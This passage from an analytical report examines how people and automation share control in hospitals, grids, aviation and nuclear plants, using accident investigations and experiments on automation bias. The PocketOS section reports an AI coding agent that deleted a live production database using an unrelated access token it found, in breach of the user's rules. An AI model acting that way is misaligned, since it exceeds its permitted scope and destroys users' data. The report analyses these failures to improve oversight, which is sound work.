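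This theory implies that automation can make a clear cue ambiguous. Suppose software adjusts a patient's oxygen supply. A fall in the patient's oxygen level could mean that the lungs are getting worse or that the software has reduced the flow, and these require different responses. Without the software, a nurse who had not touched the valve could rule out a reduced flow. A warning score that takes no action cannot create this problem, so the problem should become more common as hospitals and grid operators adopt agents that act.

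Woods and Sarter add that staff need to monitor, interpret and communicate more when something goes wrong. Software that is awkward to question or redirect therefore adds work when they are least able to handle it. A screen that explains the software's reasoning in six steps may be useful on a quiet afternoon but a burden when three patients are deteriorating.

### Controllers, feedback and unsafe actions

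System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards before an accident happens. It treats both people and software as controllers, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical guidance on applying it. A controller takes control actions that affect a process and receives feedback from it. The controller's beliefs about the process are called its process model. They cover the process's current state, the ways it can change and the relationships that must hold among its variables (Thomas, 2018, *STPA intro*). A decision rule, or control algorithm, uses these beliefs to select an action.

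*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to two control actions, giving fluids and escalating.

| How the action is unsafe | Giving fluids | Calling a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A patient with sepsis gets no fluid | Nobody calls about a deteriorating patient |
| Harmful in the circumstances | A patient who cannot clear the fluid gets the full dose | A needless call takes the doctor away from a sicker patient |
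| Too early or too late | The infusion starts after organs have begun to fail | The call comes too late for the doctor to help |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The infusion continues while fluid collects in the lungs | The nurse stops watching before the doctor has taken over |

A rule such as "if in doubt, call" addresses only the first row of the last column.

Unsafe actions often come from a wrong process model, and *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes missing and delayed feedback among the causes. An ambiguous cue can also cause a wrong model. The feedback is accurate and on time, but it fits two states, and the controller takes the right action for the wrong one. Thomas (2018) gives the example of an airliner that landed at Warsaw in 1993 on a wet runway in a crosswind. Its software worked as designed, but it delayed the brakes because the wheels were not yet bearing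 enough weight or turning fast enough for it to treat the aircraft as on the ground.

STPA can also show how an action that is correct in one place does harm in another. Suppose two neighbouring power grid operators, North and South, each have a line between the same two points. Each line can safely carry 600 megawatts. North's line is carrying 650 and South's 250, so North's software disconnects North's line to protect it. All 900 megawatts then flow through South's line, overloading it.

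```
North's software → disconnects North's line → North's line is safe → feedback: "safe"
                              ↓
                power moves to South's line → South's line overloads → no feedback to North
```

North's readings were accurate and its decision rule worked as intended, so the action would pass a test of North's software alone. The hazard comes from missing feedback, because North's process model does not include South's line. Measuring North's own line more accurately would not help, but sharing South's readings or requiring North to call South before disconnecting could prevent the overload. The Henderson dispute had the same structure, since a blood pressure cuff would not have detected fluid in the woman's lungs.

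*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI systems and makes the same point, that harm can follow even when every component behaves as intended. However, it works through only a simple control loop and leaves for later research the case where a person and an AI share control, which is the usual arrangement in a hospital or control room. STPA also lists possible accidents but not how often they would happen, so a designer can use it to decide where to look for problems but not to tell which of two designs is safer.

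### Keep a person in command

Researchers draw three different conclusions from this body of theory. One is that a person should stay in command, chiefly because people have information that software lacks. A person may also recognise a situation the designers did not anticipate. Without that check, software can take an action that fits its model of the world but not the actual world, a failure that *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes. Woods and Sarter found that crews' expertise usually made up for poorly designed automation, which helps to explain why most breakdowns in coordination did not end in accidents. Accident records leave out most of these rescues and so understate what people contribute.

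Endsley supports this position in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, arguing that AI is most effective when it supports people. This requires more than leaving someone to watch a screen. Kaber and Endsley proposed intermediate levels of automation, in which person and computer share the work so that the person stays involved. They tested ten levels on students in a simulated control task that involved clearing coloured boxes from a screen. The students did best when the computer helped to carry out actions, and less well when it also helped to generate options. This is a concern for decision support, much of which generates options, although results from students doing this task may not apply to clinicians.

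The main objection is that people can end up in command in name only. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Endsley concedes that people are poor at monitoring AI, and adds that faults become harder to spot as systems improve. Better software would therefore make fewer errors, but people would be less able to catch them.

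Evidence for this position would show that, in ambiguous cases, people correct more software errors than they introduce errors of their own, and do so in time. Evidence against it would show that people approve wrong recommendations about as often as right ones, or that their overrides lead to worse outcomes than the software's advice would have.

### Automate further

Bainbridge's argument can also support the opposite policy of removing the handover altogether, if people can't watch for rare failures and are badly prepared to take over. Bainbridge accepted this for failures that develop within seconds, where a reliable automatic response is necessary "whatever the investment needed". If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the automation should do it without waiting for human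 approval. The case for removing the handover is stronger where calls to a human often go unanswered, and it grows stronger as software improves, because the limits on human attention remain the same.

One difficulty is that many control settings have no safe state to shut down to. An operator can stop a pump, but a patient's condition keeps changing. Removing the operator also leaves an ambiguous cue ambiguous, and the software still has to choose an action. In a later review of Bainbridge, Strauch objects that human error remains without operators, because people are still part of the wider system. They design it, maintain it and decide where to use it, and their mistakes may stay hidden until an unusual case exposes them.

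To support further automation, a study would have to compare the same software with and without a human handover and find less total harm without the handover. It would have to count unnecessary actions as well as missed emergencies, and run long enough to include rare events. Evidence against further automation would be records of operators preventing serious harm by stopping automatic actions, if that harm outweighed the harm from their own delays and mistakes.

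### Design and test the person and the machine as one system

Woods and Sarter treat the operator and the automation as a single team whose failures are often failures of coordination, rather than blaming one or the other. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) supports this view with a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. They found that cues could be too ambiguous or unreliable for crews to diagnose what the automation was doing. Crews could also be unsure who or what had authority over a function, and control could pass to them late and abruptly. The Henderson dispute involved similar problems in a different industry. The 18 selected aviation cases can show how such problems develop, but they can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

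Testing the software alone will miss failures of coordination between people and software. Woods therefore recommends testing them together, by disrupting ongoing work and measuring how well they coordinate during and after the disruption. A hospital could apply this by giving a ward team a misleading sepsis alert during a busy simulated shift, with the usual doctor unavailable, and recording who decides and when. Woods reports that in such studies AI assistance helped or harmed performance depending on how difficult the problem was, and that explanations from the AI did not improve joint performance. Averaging a team's results across problems could hide the effect of difficulty.

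This position has its own weaknesses. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the field's standard remedies of training, procedures and better design can themselves make a problem worse. An extra checklist meant to protect a patient, for instance, takes time away from that patient's care. Researchers can also easily describe almost any accident as a coordination failure afterwards, so only predictions they make beforehand can support the theory.

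To justify testing staff and software together, joint tests would need to reveal failures that separate tests miss. Hospitals or grid operators with the same software and similar staff would also need to get different results when their handover arrangements differ. If the team's results could be calculated from the separate accuracy of the person and the software, joint testing would add little, and the money would be better spent on improving either one.

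## What accident investigations show

Human factors theory predicts that people who take over from automation will often notice that something is wrong before they can tell what it is. Accident investigators have reconstructed several emergencies in enough detail to follow this minute by minute. These include Three Mile Island in 1979, the North American blackout of 2003, the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and the Iberian blackout of 2025. The automation in these cases consisted of relays, fixed rules and conventional software, not modern AI. Two incidents from 2026 did involve modern AI, but the public information about them comes from the companies concerned and from journalists, not from an official inquiry.

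### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down, all as designed. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

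When the valve's light on the control panel went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the control circuit was commanding the valve to open. It would go dark whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so the operators could not tell from the light which had happened.

Other readings could have distinguished between the two explanations, but each also had a harmless interpretation. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, described a hot drain pipe downstream of the valve. One emergency procedure treated a temperature above 200°F as a sign of an open valve, but the operators testified that the pipe usually ran hot because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time. The water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, was also high, which normally means the system holds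 plenty of water. This time, water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and steam was pushing the level up while the total amount of water fell.

The operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 had been trained to avoid overfilling the reactor's cooling system. When emergency pumps started automatically, the operators shut one down and throttled the other. This was a reasonable precaution against overfilling, but the system was leaking, and less water went in than was escaping. About half the core eventually melted, although little radiation reached the public. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

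Help was available from a shift supervisor on duty and, about two hours into the accident, from a representative of the reactor's manufacturer. On a conference call with plant managers, the representative asked whether anyone had shut the backup valve behind the relief valve. Someone closed it at 6:22 a.m. Accounts differ on whether that question prompted the closure or a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. In both accounts, the idea seems to have come from someone who had not spent the night working from the first explanation.

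### The 2003 blackout: silence and inconclusive calls

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without any sign on the operators' screens. The control room had no alarms for most of the afternoon. A screen without alarms could mean either a healthy grid or failed software. The silent failure was contrary to Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should "fail obviously". Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected.

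The final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) shows that many people each knew part of what was wrong. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed, and restarted one at 15:08, but did not check with the operators that alarms were working again. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, had called about a line the two companies shared, which had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and could not confirm it. A second call about the same line at 15:19 also ended without confirmation. The callers had evidence of a real event, but the person they called judged it against a screen that showed no sign of one.

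The regional coordinator, which monitored the wider grid, was little help because its analysis software was not properly in service for much of the afternoon. It also had no joint procedure with the neighbouring coordinator for handling a danger that one of them saw in the other's territory. The calls reached people, but nobody had settled what a utility must do when a neighbour reports trouble that the utility's own instruments do not show.

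FirstEnergy could have cut off some customers to relieve the remaining lines. The task force estimated that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about one-fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. But without alarms, an operator who ordered the cut would have deliberately blacked out part of a city based on a few puzzling phone calls.

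The last important decision was automated. At 16:05:57 a protective relay disconnected the line between Sammis and Star, two points on the Ohio grid. The relay had measured high current and low voltage, which usually indicate a short circuit but can also occur when a line is overloaded on a weakened grid. This line had no short circuit. The relay worked as designed, but it removed a line the grid badly needed. Power moved to other lines, more relays responded in the same way, and within about seven minutes some 50 million people had lost electricity.

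### Air France 447: a warning that stopped

Early on 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain rested. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed those minutes from the flight recorders in its 2012 final report.

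The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Recovery requires lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped even though the stall had become much worse. The software rejected the sensor values behind the warning as invalid whenever measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, a speed at which no airliner should be flying.

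Silence from the stall warning could therefore mean that the stall was over or that it had become too severe for the system to measure. When the pilot later lowered the nose for a moment, the measured speed rose, the values became valid, and the warning returned. To anyone in the cockpit, lowering the nose seemed to have caused the problem, although it was the correct action.

The pilot said the aircraft seemed to be going extremely fast, which would have been a reason to keep the nose up. The BEA listed several possible reasons why nobody responded to the stall warning, including that the crew may have mistaken the stall for excessive speed or dismissed earlier brief warnings as false. The BEA could not tell from the recordings which reason was right.

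The co-pilots escalated by calling the captain repeatedly. He had left them without clear instructions on how to divide the work, and he returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds of his return, about two and three-quarter minutes before the crash, the warning stopped, and the crew lost their most useful cue. An escalation path that specified only whom to call would have done little to help them.

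### The Iberian blackout: curing one problem and feeding another

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. According to Digital Substation, restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. In the half-hour before the blackout, operators had dealt with two oscillations, which are slow swings in power, voltage and frequency that can disconnect parts of a grid if they grow. In the second, the whole peninsula's grid swung against the rest of the continental European grid about once every five seconds.

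The operators reduced exports from Spain to France, changed the operating mode of a direct-current link between the two countries and connected additional lines in southern Spain. The expert panel that investigated the blackout found that these steps worked against the oscillations but that "their nature led to an increase in voltage", as quoted in T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. A lightly loaded high-voltage line tends to raise the voltage around it, so voltage rises when operators send less power through the lines or connect more of them.

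It is harder to say how much this contributed to the blackout. Modern Power Systems reports that voltage stayed between 390 and 420 kilovolts after the second oscillation and then began to rise again. One minute before the blackout, it was still below 420 kilovolts and there was no notable oscillation. Then power stations reduced their output or disconnected, voltage surged, and more stations disconnected in response. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation.

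The panel's final report attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, not to the operators' steps alone. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators that set up the panel, lists among them the oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that voltage in Spain was overly sensitive that morning to changes in generation, exchanges with neighbouring countries and the operators' own actions. The same steps might have been harmless on a grid with better voltage control, and leaving the oscillations alone would also have carried risk.

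The operators recognised the oscillations and chose measures that stopped them, so the oscillations were not an especially ambiguous cue. It was uncertain how much room was left for voltage to rise. In that respect the case resembles the dispute in Henderson and the STPA example of two neighbouring grids.

The operators had people to call in France about the oscillations, because they needed French cooperation to reduce exports, but they had fewer options for controlling voltage. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between active and reactive power instead of responding to voltage, so only certain conventional stations could help control it. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, the grid operator asked for one more of these stations to start up, but it could not be ready until about 14:00.

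### PocketOS: a coding agent and a live database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. The AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it took nine seconds.

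The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. This cue had many possible explanations, most of them harmless, and none required a deletion. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which held live data. It searched for a way to do so and found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider.

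When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote a reply that assumed from the start that it was at fault. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model that is told of a disaster and asked to explain it will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the action. The commands the agent ran are better evidence, and both companies agree on those.

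*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as a case of missing scope. The user meant the agent to stay in staging, but the instruction did not enforce that limit. Crane had given the agent safety rules and says it broke every one. One rule that the agent quoted back prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. A person would probably have understood its purpose. Read literally, though, the rule did not cover storage volumes, so it could not serve as a trigger for escalating their deletion. Nothing outside the agent would have stopped a deletion and sent it to a person for review.

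A developer could have answered a question in a minute or two. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but the same deletion through the programming interface, which agents use, took effect at once. Railway removed that difference within days (Railway, 2026).

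The two accounts also conflict over token permissions. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both have an interest in the answer, and no independent investigator has resolved the dispute.

The deletion also produced a second ambiguous cue, this time for people, because PocketOS's backups disappeared from the screen along with the database. Crane concluded that the backups were gone, which Railway's documentation supported, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails while their customers waited at the counter. Much of that work happened because PocketOS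 did not know that Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

### The Chinese ship: a guess in the format of a report

During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. In September, the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false.

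Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the claim arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

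Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered then that AI had helped to produce it and that it was wrong about the cargo, according to a CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). CNN does not name the officials or explain what made them look, so there is no way to tell whether they caught the error through a routine review before any boarding or because one person had doubts. A routine review would be a defined safeguard that worked, whereas one person's doubt would make the case more like Henderson, where a physician happened to be within earshot.

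Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That description may fit the analyst, although nobody has published what contrary evidence the analyst had. It fits the people who received the report less well, since they apparently did not know that AI was involved. They trusted a familiar format from a colleague. The claim went up the chain of command without the doubt that should have accompanied it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that poor analysts have always left out how uncertain their sources were, and that AI makes this easier.

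It is also unclear whether the original cue was ambiguous. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the real cargo. If the ship carried industrial parts with both civilian and nuclear uses, the manifest had two plausible explanations and the chatbot gave the alarming one. The chatbot invented the nuclear connection if the cargo was grain. A second analyst might have caught either error, but in the case of industrial parts would have needed more information about the ship than the manifest contained.

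The whole account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three Democratic senators asked for investigations by inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government agencies. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination".

### The six cases side by side

| Case | Cue | Rival explanations | Who could have been called | What the chosen action caused |
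|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Dark valve light, high water level | Valve closed and system full, or valve open and water boiling | Plant managers and the manufacturer | Operators cut emergency cooling, and about half the core melted |
| 2003 blackout | No alarms, despite a neighbour's calls | Healthy grid, or failed alarm software | Computer staff, neighbours, regional coordinator | Operators cut off nobody, and 50 million people lost power |
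| Air France 447 | Stall warning stops | Stall over, or too severe to measure | The captain, who came after 90 seconds | The nose stayed up and the aircraft fell into the sea |
| Iberian blackout | Oscillations | Voltage has room to rise, or very little | French operators, and a few power stations able to control voltage | Oscillations stopped, but voltage rose |
| PocketOS | Credentials that do not match | Volume holds test data, or live data | A developer | The agent deleted live data, which Railway later recovered |
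| Chinese ship | Intelligence about the manifest | Nuclear components, or some other cargo | Other analysts, senior officers | Aircraft took off, and officials stopped the boarding |

In three of the accidents, the misleading cue was the absence of a signal: an unlit indicator light, a screen with no new alarms, and a warning that stopped. People tend to assume that no signal means no problem. A system can prevent this mistake only if operators can tell whether all is well or the system has stopped measuring.

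The cases only partly support the idea that a call to someone else would have helped. At Three Mile Island, a fresh participant probably worked out what was wrong, but two hours too late. The captain of Air France 447 arrived quickly but did not work out what was wrong. FirstEnergy received several calls and learned little from them. People did communicate in these three cases, but they lacked a way to test one explanation against the other in the time they had. PocketOS is the clearest case in which a call would have helped, because a developer would have known at once that nobody wanted a volume deleted.

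### Hindsight

Readers of these accounts already know which explanation was right, so the cues look clearer than they were at the time. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms sounded within minutes. A reader sees the evidence from the drain pipe as one of two or three relevant facts, but the operators had to pick it out from everything else competing for their attention.

Experiments show that knowing the outcome strongly affects such judgements. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 real anaesthesia cases that had ended badly. They prepared two versions of each case, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

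The same bias affects judgements about escalation. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a computer warning of an American missile launch, judged it false and did not alert his superiors. He was right and became famous for it. Had the missiles been real, an inquiry would have described the same decision as withholding a critical warning from the people entitled to decide.

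Investigators can reduce the problem by setting out what each person could see at each moment, as the BEA did, and by asking how often the same cue had been harmless. The drain pipe had already been hot for some time, which makes its heat a less obvious warning than it first appears. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, none of the oscillations violated the criteria European grid operators use to classify incidents, according to an extract of the final report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The voltage surge in Spain did not count as a violation either, because it stayed above the limit for 16 seconds and the rules require more than 30. Operators following those criteria would have had no formal sign of an emergency until it was almost over.

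### The rescues that nobody counts

Most inquiries take place after harm has occurred. European rules required an expert panel for the Iberian event because it ended in a blackout. If voltage had settled after the second oscillation, the operators' steps would have been a minor success, and few people outside the control room would have heard of them.

Incidents that end safely do sometimes get a full investigation. In January 2021 the continental European grid split in two, and operators reconnected it with no major effect on consumers. ENTSO-E (2021) still convened a panel, which made 22 recommendations. In its investigation of the Air France 447 crash, the BEA also examined 13 earlier flights on which similar Airbus aircraft had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings. Stall warnings sounded on nine of them, yet all 13 crews kept control. Losing reliable airspeed readings and getting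 a stall warning were therefore not enough to cause a crash, so an explanation of Air France 447 has to include what differed on that flight.

Investigating a near miss helps only if the findings reach others who could face the same problem. In September 1977, a relief valve of the kind that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators reduced the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did. But the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, the operators recognised the stuck valve after about 20 minutes, and there was no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the Kemeny Commission found that the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

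Selection bias is a worse problem for the two AI cases. The PocketOS case became known because the company's founder published an angry account, and the ship case because four people spoke to CNN. The senators asked investigators to find out whether other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed. Nobody has counted the coding agents that stopped to ask before deleting something, or the intelligence reports in which an analyst caught a chatbot's error.

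Accident reports can mislead because they leave out the cases that ended safely. Suppose, as a made-up example, that control rooms meet 1,000 ambiguous cues. Staff wait for more information in 900 cases, 9 of which end in an accident, and act at once in the other 100, 5 of which do. Acting at once is five times as risky (5% against 1%), but waiting features in 9 of the 14 accident reports, or 64%, so someone who read only those reports would think waiting was more dangerous. Correcting that mistake requires data on the 986 cases that nobody investigated. Similarly, gaps in the escalation path appear in most of the six cases here, but that cannot establish how much such gaps raise the risk, because nobody knows how many control rooms have the same gaps and no accident.

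## Experiments with operators and clinicians

Experimenters can give many people the same case, with and without AI advice, and make some of the advice wrong on purpose. This allows comparisons that accident reports can't provide. But experiments are less realistic, since the patient is usually a chart on a screen and nobody comes to harm.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published one of the largest of these experiments in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They describe it for general readers in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern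 for the others.

All participants saw the patient's vital signs and test results. Across four conditions, an AI early warning tool added nothing, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both. Some predictions were accurate and others were badly misleading. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and the analysis accounted for those differences.

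When the predictions were most correct, participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are relative to how well nurses without AI separated emergency patients from the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses without AI gave emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points, and a fall of 100% would eliminate it. A fall of 120% would turn the gap into −0.6, meaning that nurses were more concerned about the stable patients than about those in danger. The percentages therefore don't mean that nurses made twice as many mistakes, and they can't be converted directly into a number of missed emergencies.

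The worst predictions lowered performance by nearly twice as much as the best ones raised it, but a hospital might see far more good predictions than bad. In a simplified case where every prediction is of either the best or the worst kind, with an effect at the middle of its range (a 60% gain or a 108% loss), the tool would raise average performance as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. If 10% were misleading, average performance would rise by 43%. A hospital that looked only at this average might well buy the tool without learning that, for one patient in ten, it left nurses unable to tell an emergency from a stable case.

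Adding the annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and the annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". This happened even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on explanations as a safeguard.

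The result resembles the strong form of automation bias, because the contrary evidence was on the screen. A follow-up analysis by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggests that participants could not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not think the nurses were lazy or had knowingly left the decision to the software. If the analysis is correct, telling nurses to double-check the software would do little good, because they would read the chart the same way again.

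The main statistical weakness is that the study used only ten patient cases. Its 462 participants were enough to measure quite precisely how people respond to those cases, but ten cases are a weak basis for generalising to other patients. The most extreme percentages depend on the few cases with the worst predictions.

### Testing people and software together

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy when they worked without it, and its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge those same cases. Researchers who tested the two only separately would have missed this failure, and might have expected each to correct the other's mistakes.

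Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the team draws from the result: organisations should evaluate people and AI together, and across the full range of AI performance. The team has been developing its own method for this, Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. Testers choose cases on which the software does well, moderately or badly, have people work through them, and report the results separately instead of averaging them. Mediocre advice needs its own test because staff may learn to discount software that is obviously wrong, but they have less reason to suspect advice that is roughly right most of the time.

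Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, according to AI Frontiers, so a hospital can't easily pick out the staff who resist bad advice. It also can't simply fix each failure that the tests uncover, because every test misses some weaknesses and a fix can introduce new ones. Morey, Rayo and Woods would rather use the tests to find out how to help staff recognise and recover from errors that nobody foresaw.

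The method's inventors concede that it is slow and expensive and requires expertise. They also report that every joint test they have run revealed significant vulnerabilities, but they are building software to spread the method, and a test that deliberately includes a system's worst cases will nearly always find a weakness. A hospital deciding whether to use the system anyway must also know how often those cases occur on its own wards, which it cannot learn from a set of ten selected patients.

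### Does experience protect people?

An older experiment found a similar pattern among specialists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% and 46% correctly.

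Experience therefore gave some protection, though the most experienced readers still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. This seems to conflict with the claim from Ohio State that experience is a poor guide. They may both be true, because the radiologists had practised the exact task they were tested on, while years of nursing may not include much practice at judging deterioration from a chart. The Ohio State experiment also had only 12 licensed nurses, too few to settle the question.

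### Advice that arrives after the decision

Wrong advice did much less damage in an experiment on the emergency treatment of injured children. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 clinicians from six US health systems, including surgeons, emergency physicians and intensive care doctors. Each clinician assessed 12 simulated patients based on real cases, chosen because the right treatment was hard to determine. For each patient, they watched a video with a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds. They had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure.

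Participants had no AI support for three of the patients. For another three, a display gathered the reported findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. For the other six, the display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation on each treatment after the report ended. The team simulated the AI to control its errors, and gave each participant three wrong recommendations out of 12.

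The cases were ambiguous enough that participants without AI were right only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. With recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The display without recommendations did not significantly improve decisions, but it was not significantly worse than the display with them, so it is unclear how much the recommendations themselves contributed. None of the displays slowed participants down.

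Whether a recommendation was right or wrong had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy, apparently because they rarely changed their answers in response. In a third of cases, they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In most of the others, they had already made up their minds and kept their answer whatever the AI recommended. They abandoned only 2 of the 31 correct answers that were followed by a wrong recommendation, but they also kept 51 of the 66 wrong answers that were followed by a correct one.

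When participants were due to receive a recommendation, 64% of the answers they settled on before it appeared were correct, compared with 55% or 56% under the other two conditions. The recommendation cannot have improved those answers. Part of the difference arises because this group excludes people who later corrected an early mistake, but there were too few of them to account for all of it. Some of the overall benefit may therefore come from chance, from differences between the cases, or from people thinking harder when they expect a second opinion.

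Timing is at least as plausible an explanation as expertise for the contrast with the nurses. The nurses could see the prediction while they were forming a view of the patient, whereas the trauma clinicians usually saw it afterwards. Mastrianni and colleagues cite two experiments with non-experts that fit this explanation. In one, people who saw an AI prediction at the start were less likely to move away from a wrong one when they had little time. In the other, people who saw the recommendation only after making an initial decision were more likely to stick to that decision when time was short. Early advice therefore has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. In an emergency it is also likely to be less accurate, because the software has only the information the team has gathered so far.

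Clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen considered them and twelve ignored them. Several worried that going against the AI would make colleagues distrust them or get them into legal trouble. A surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting it while still junior. An online experiment in which each participant works alone doesn't reproduce these social and legal pressures, so it may understate how readily staff comply on a real ward.

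### Sepsis cases with more than one explanation

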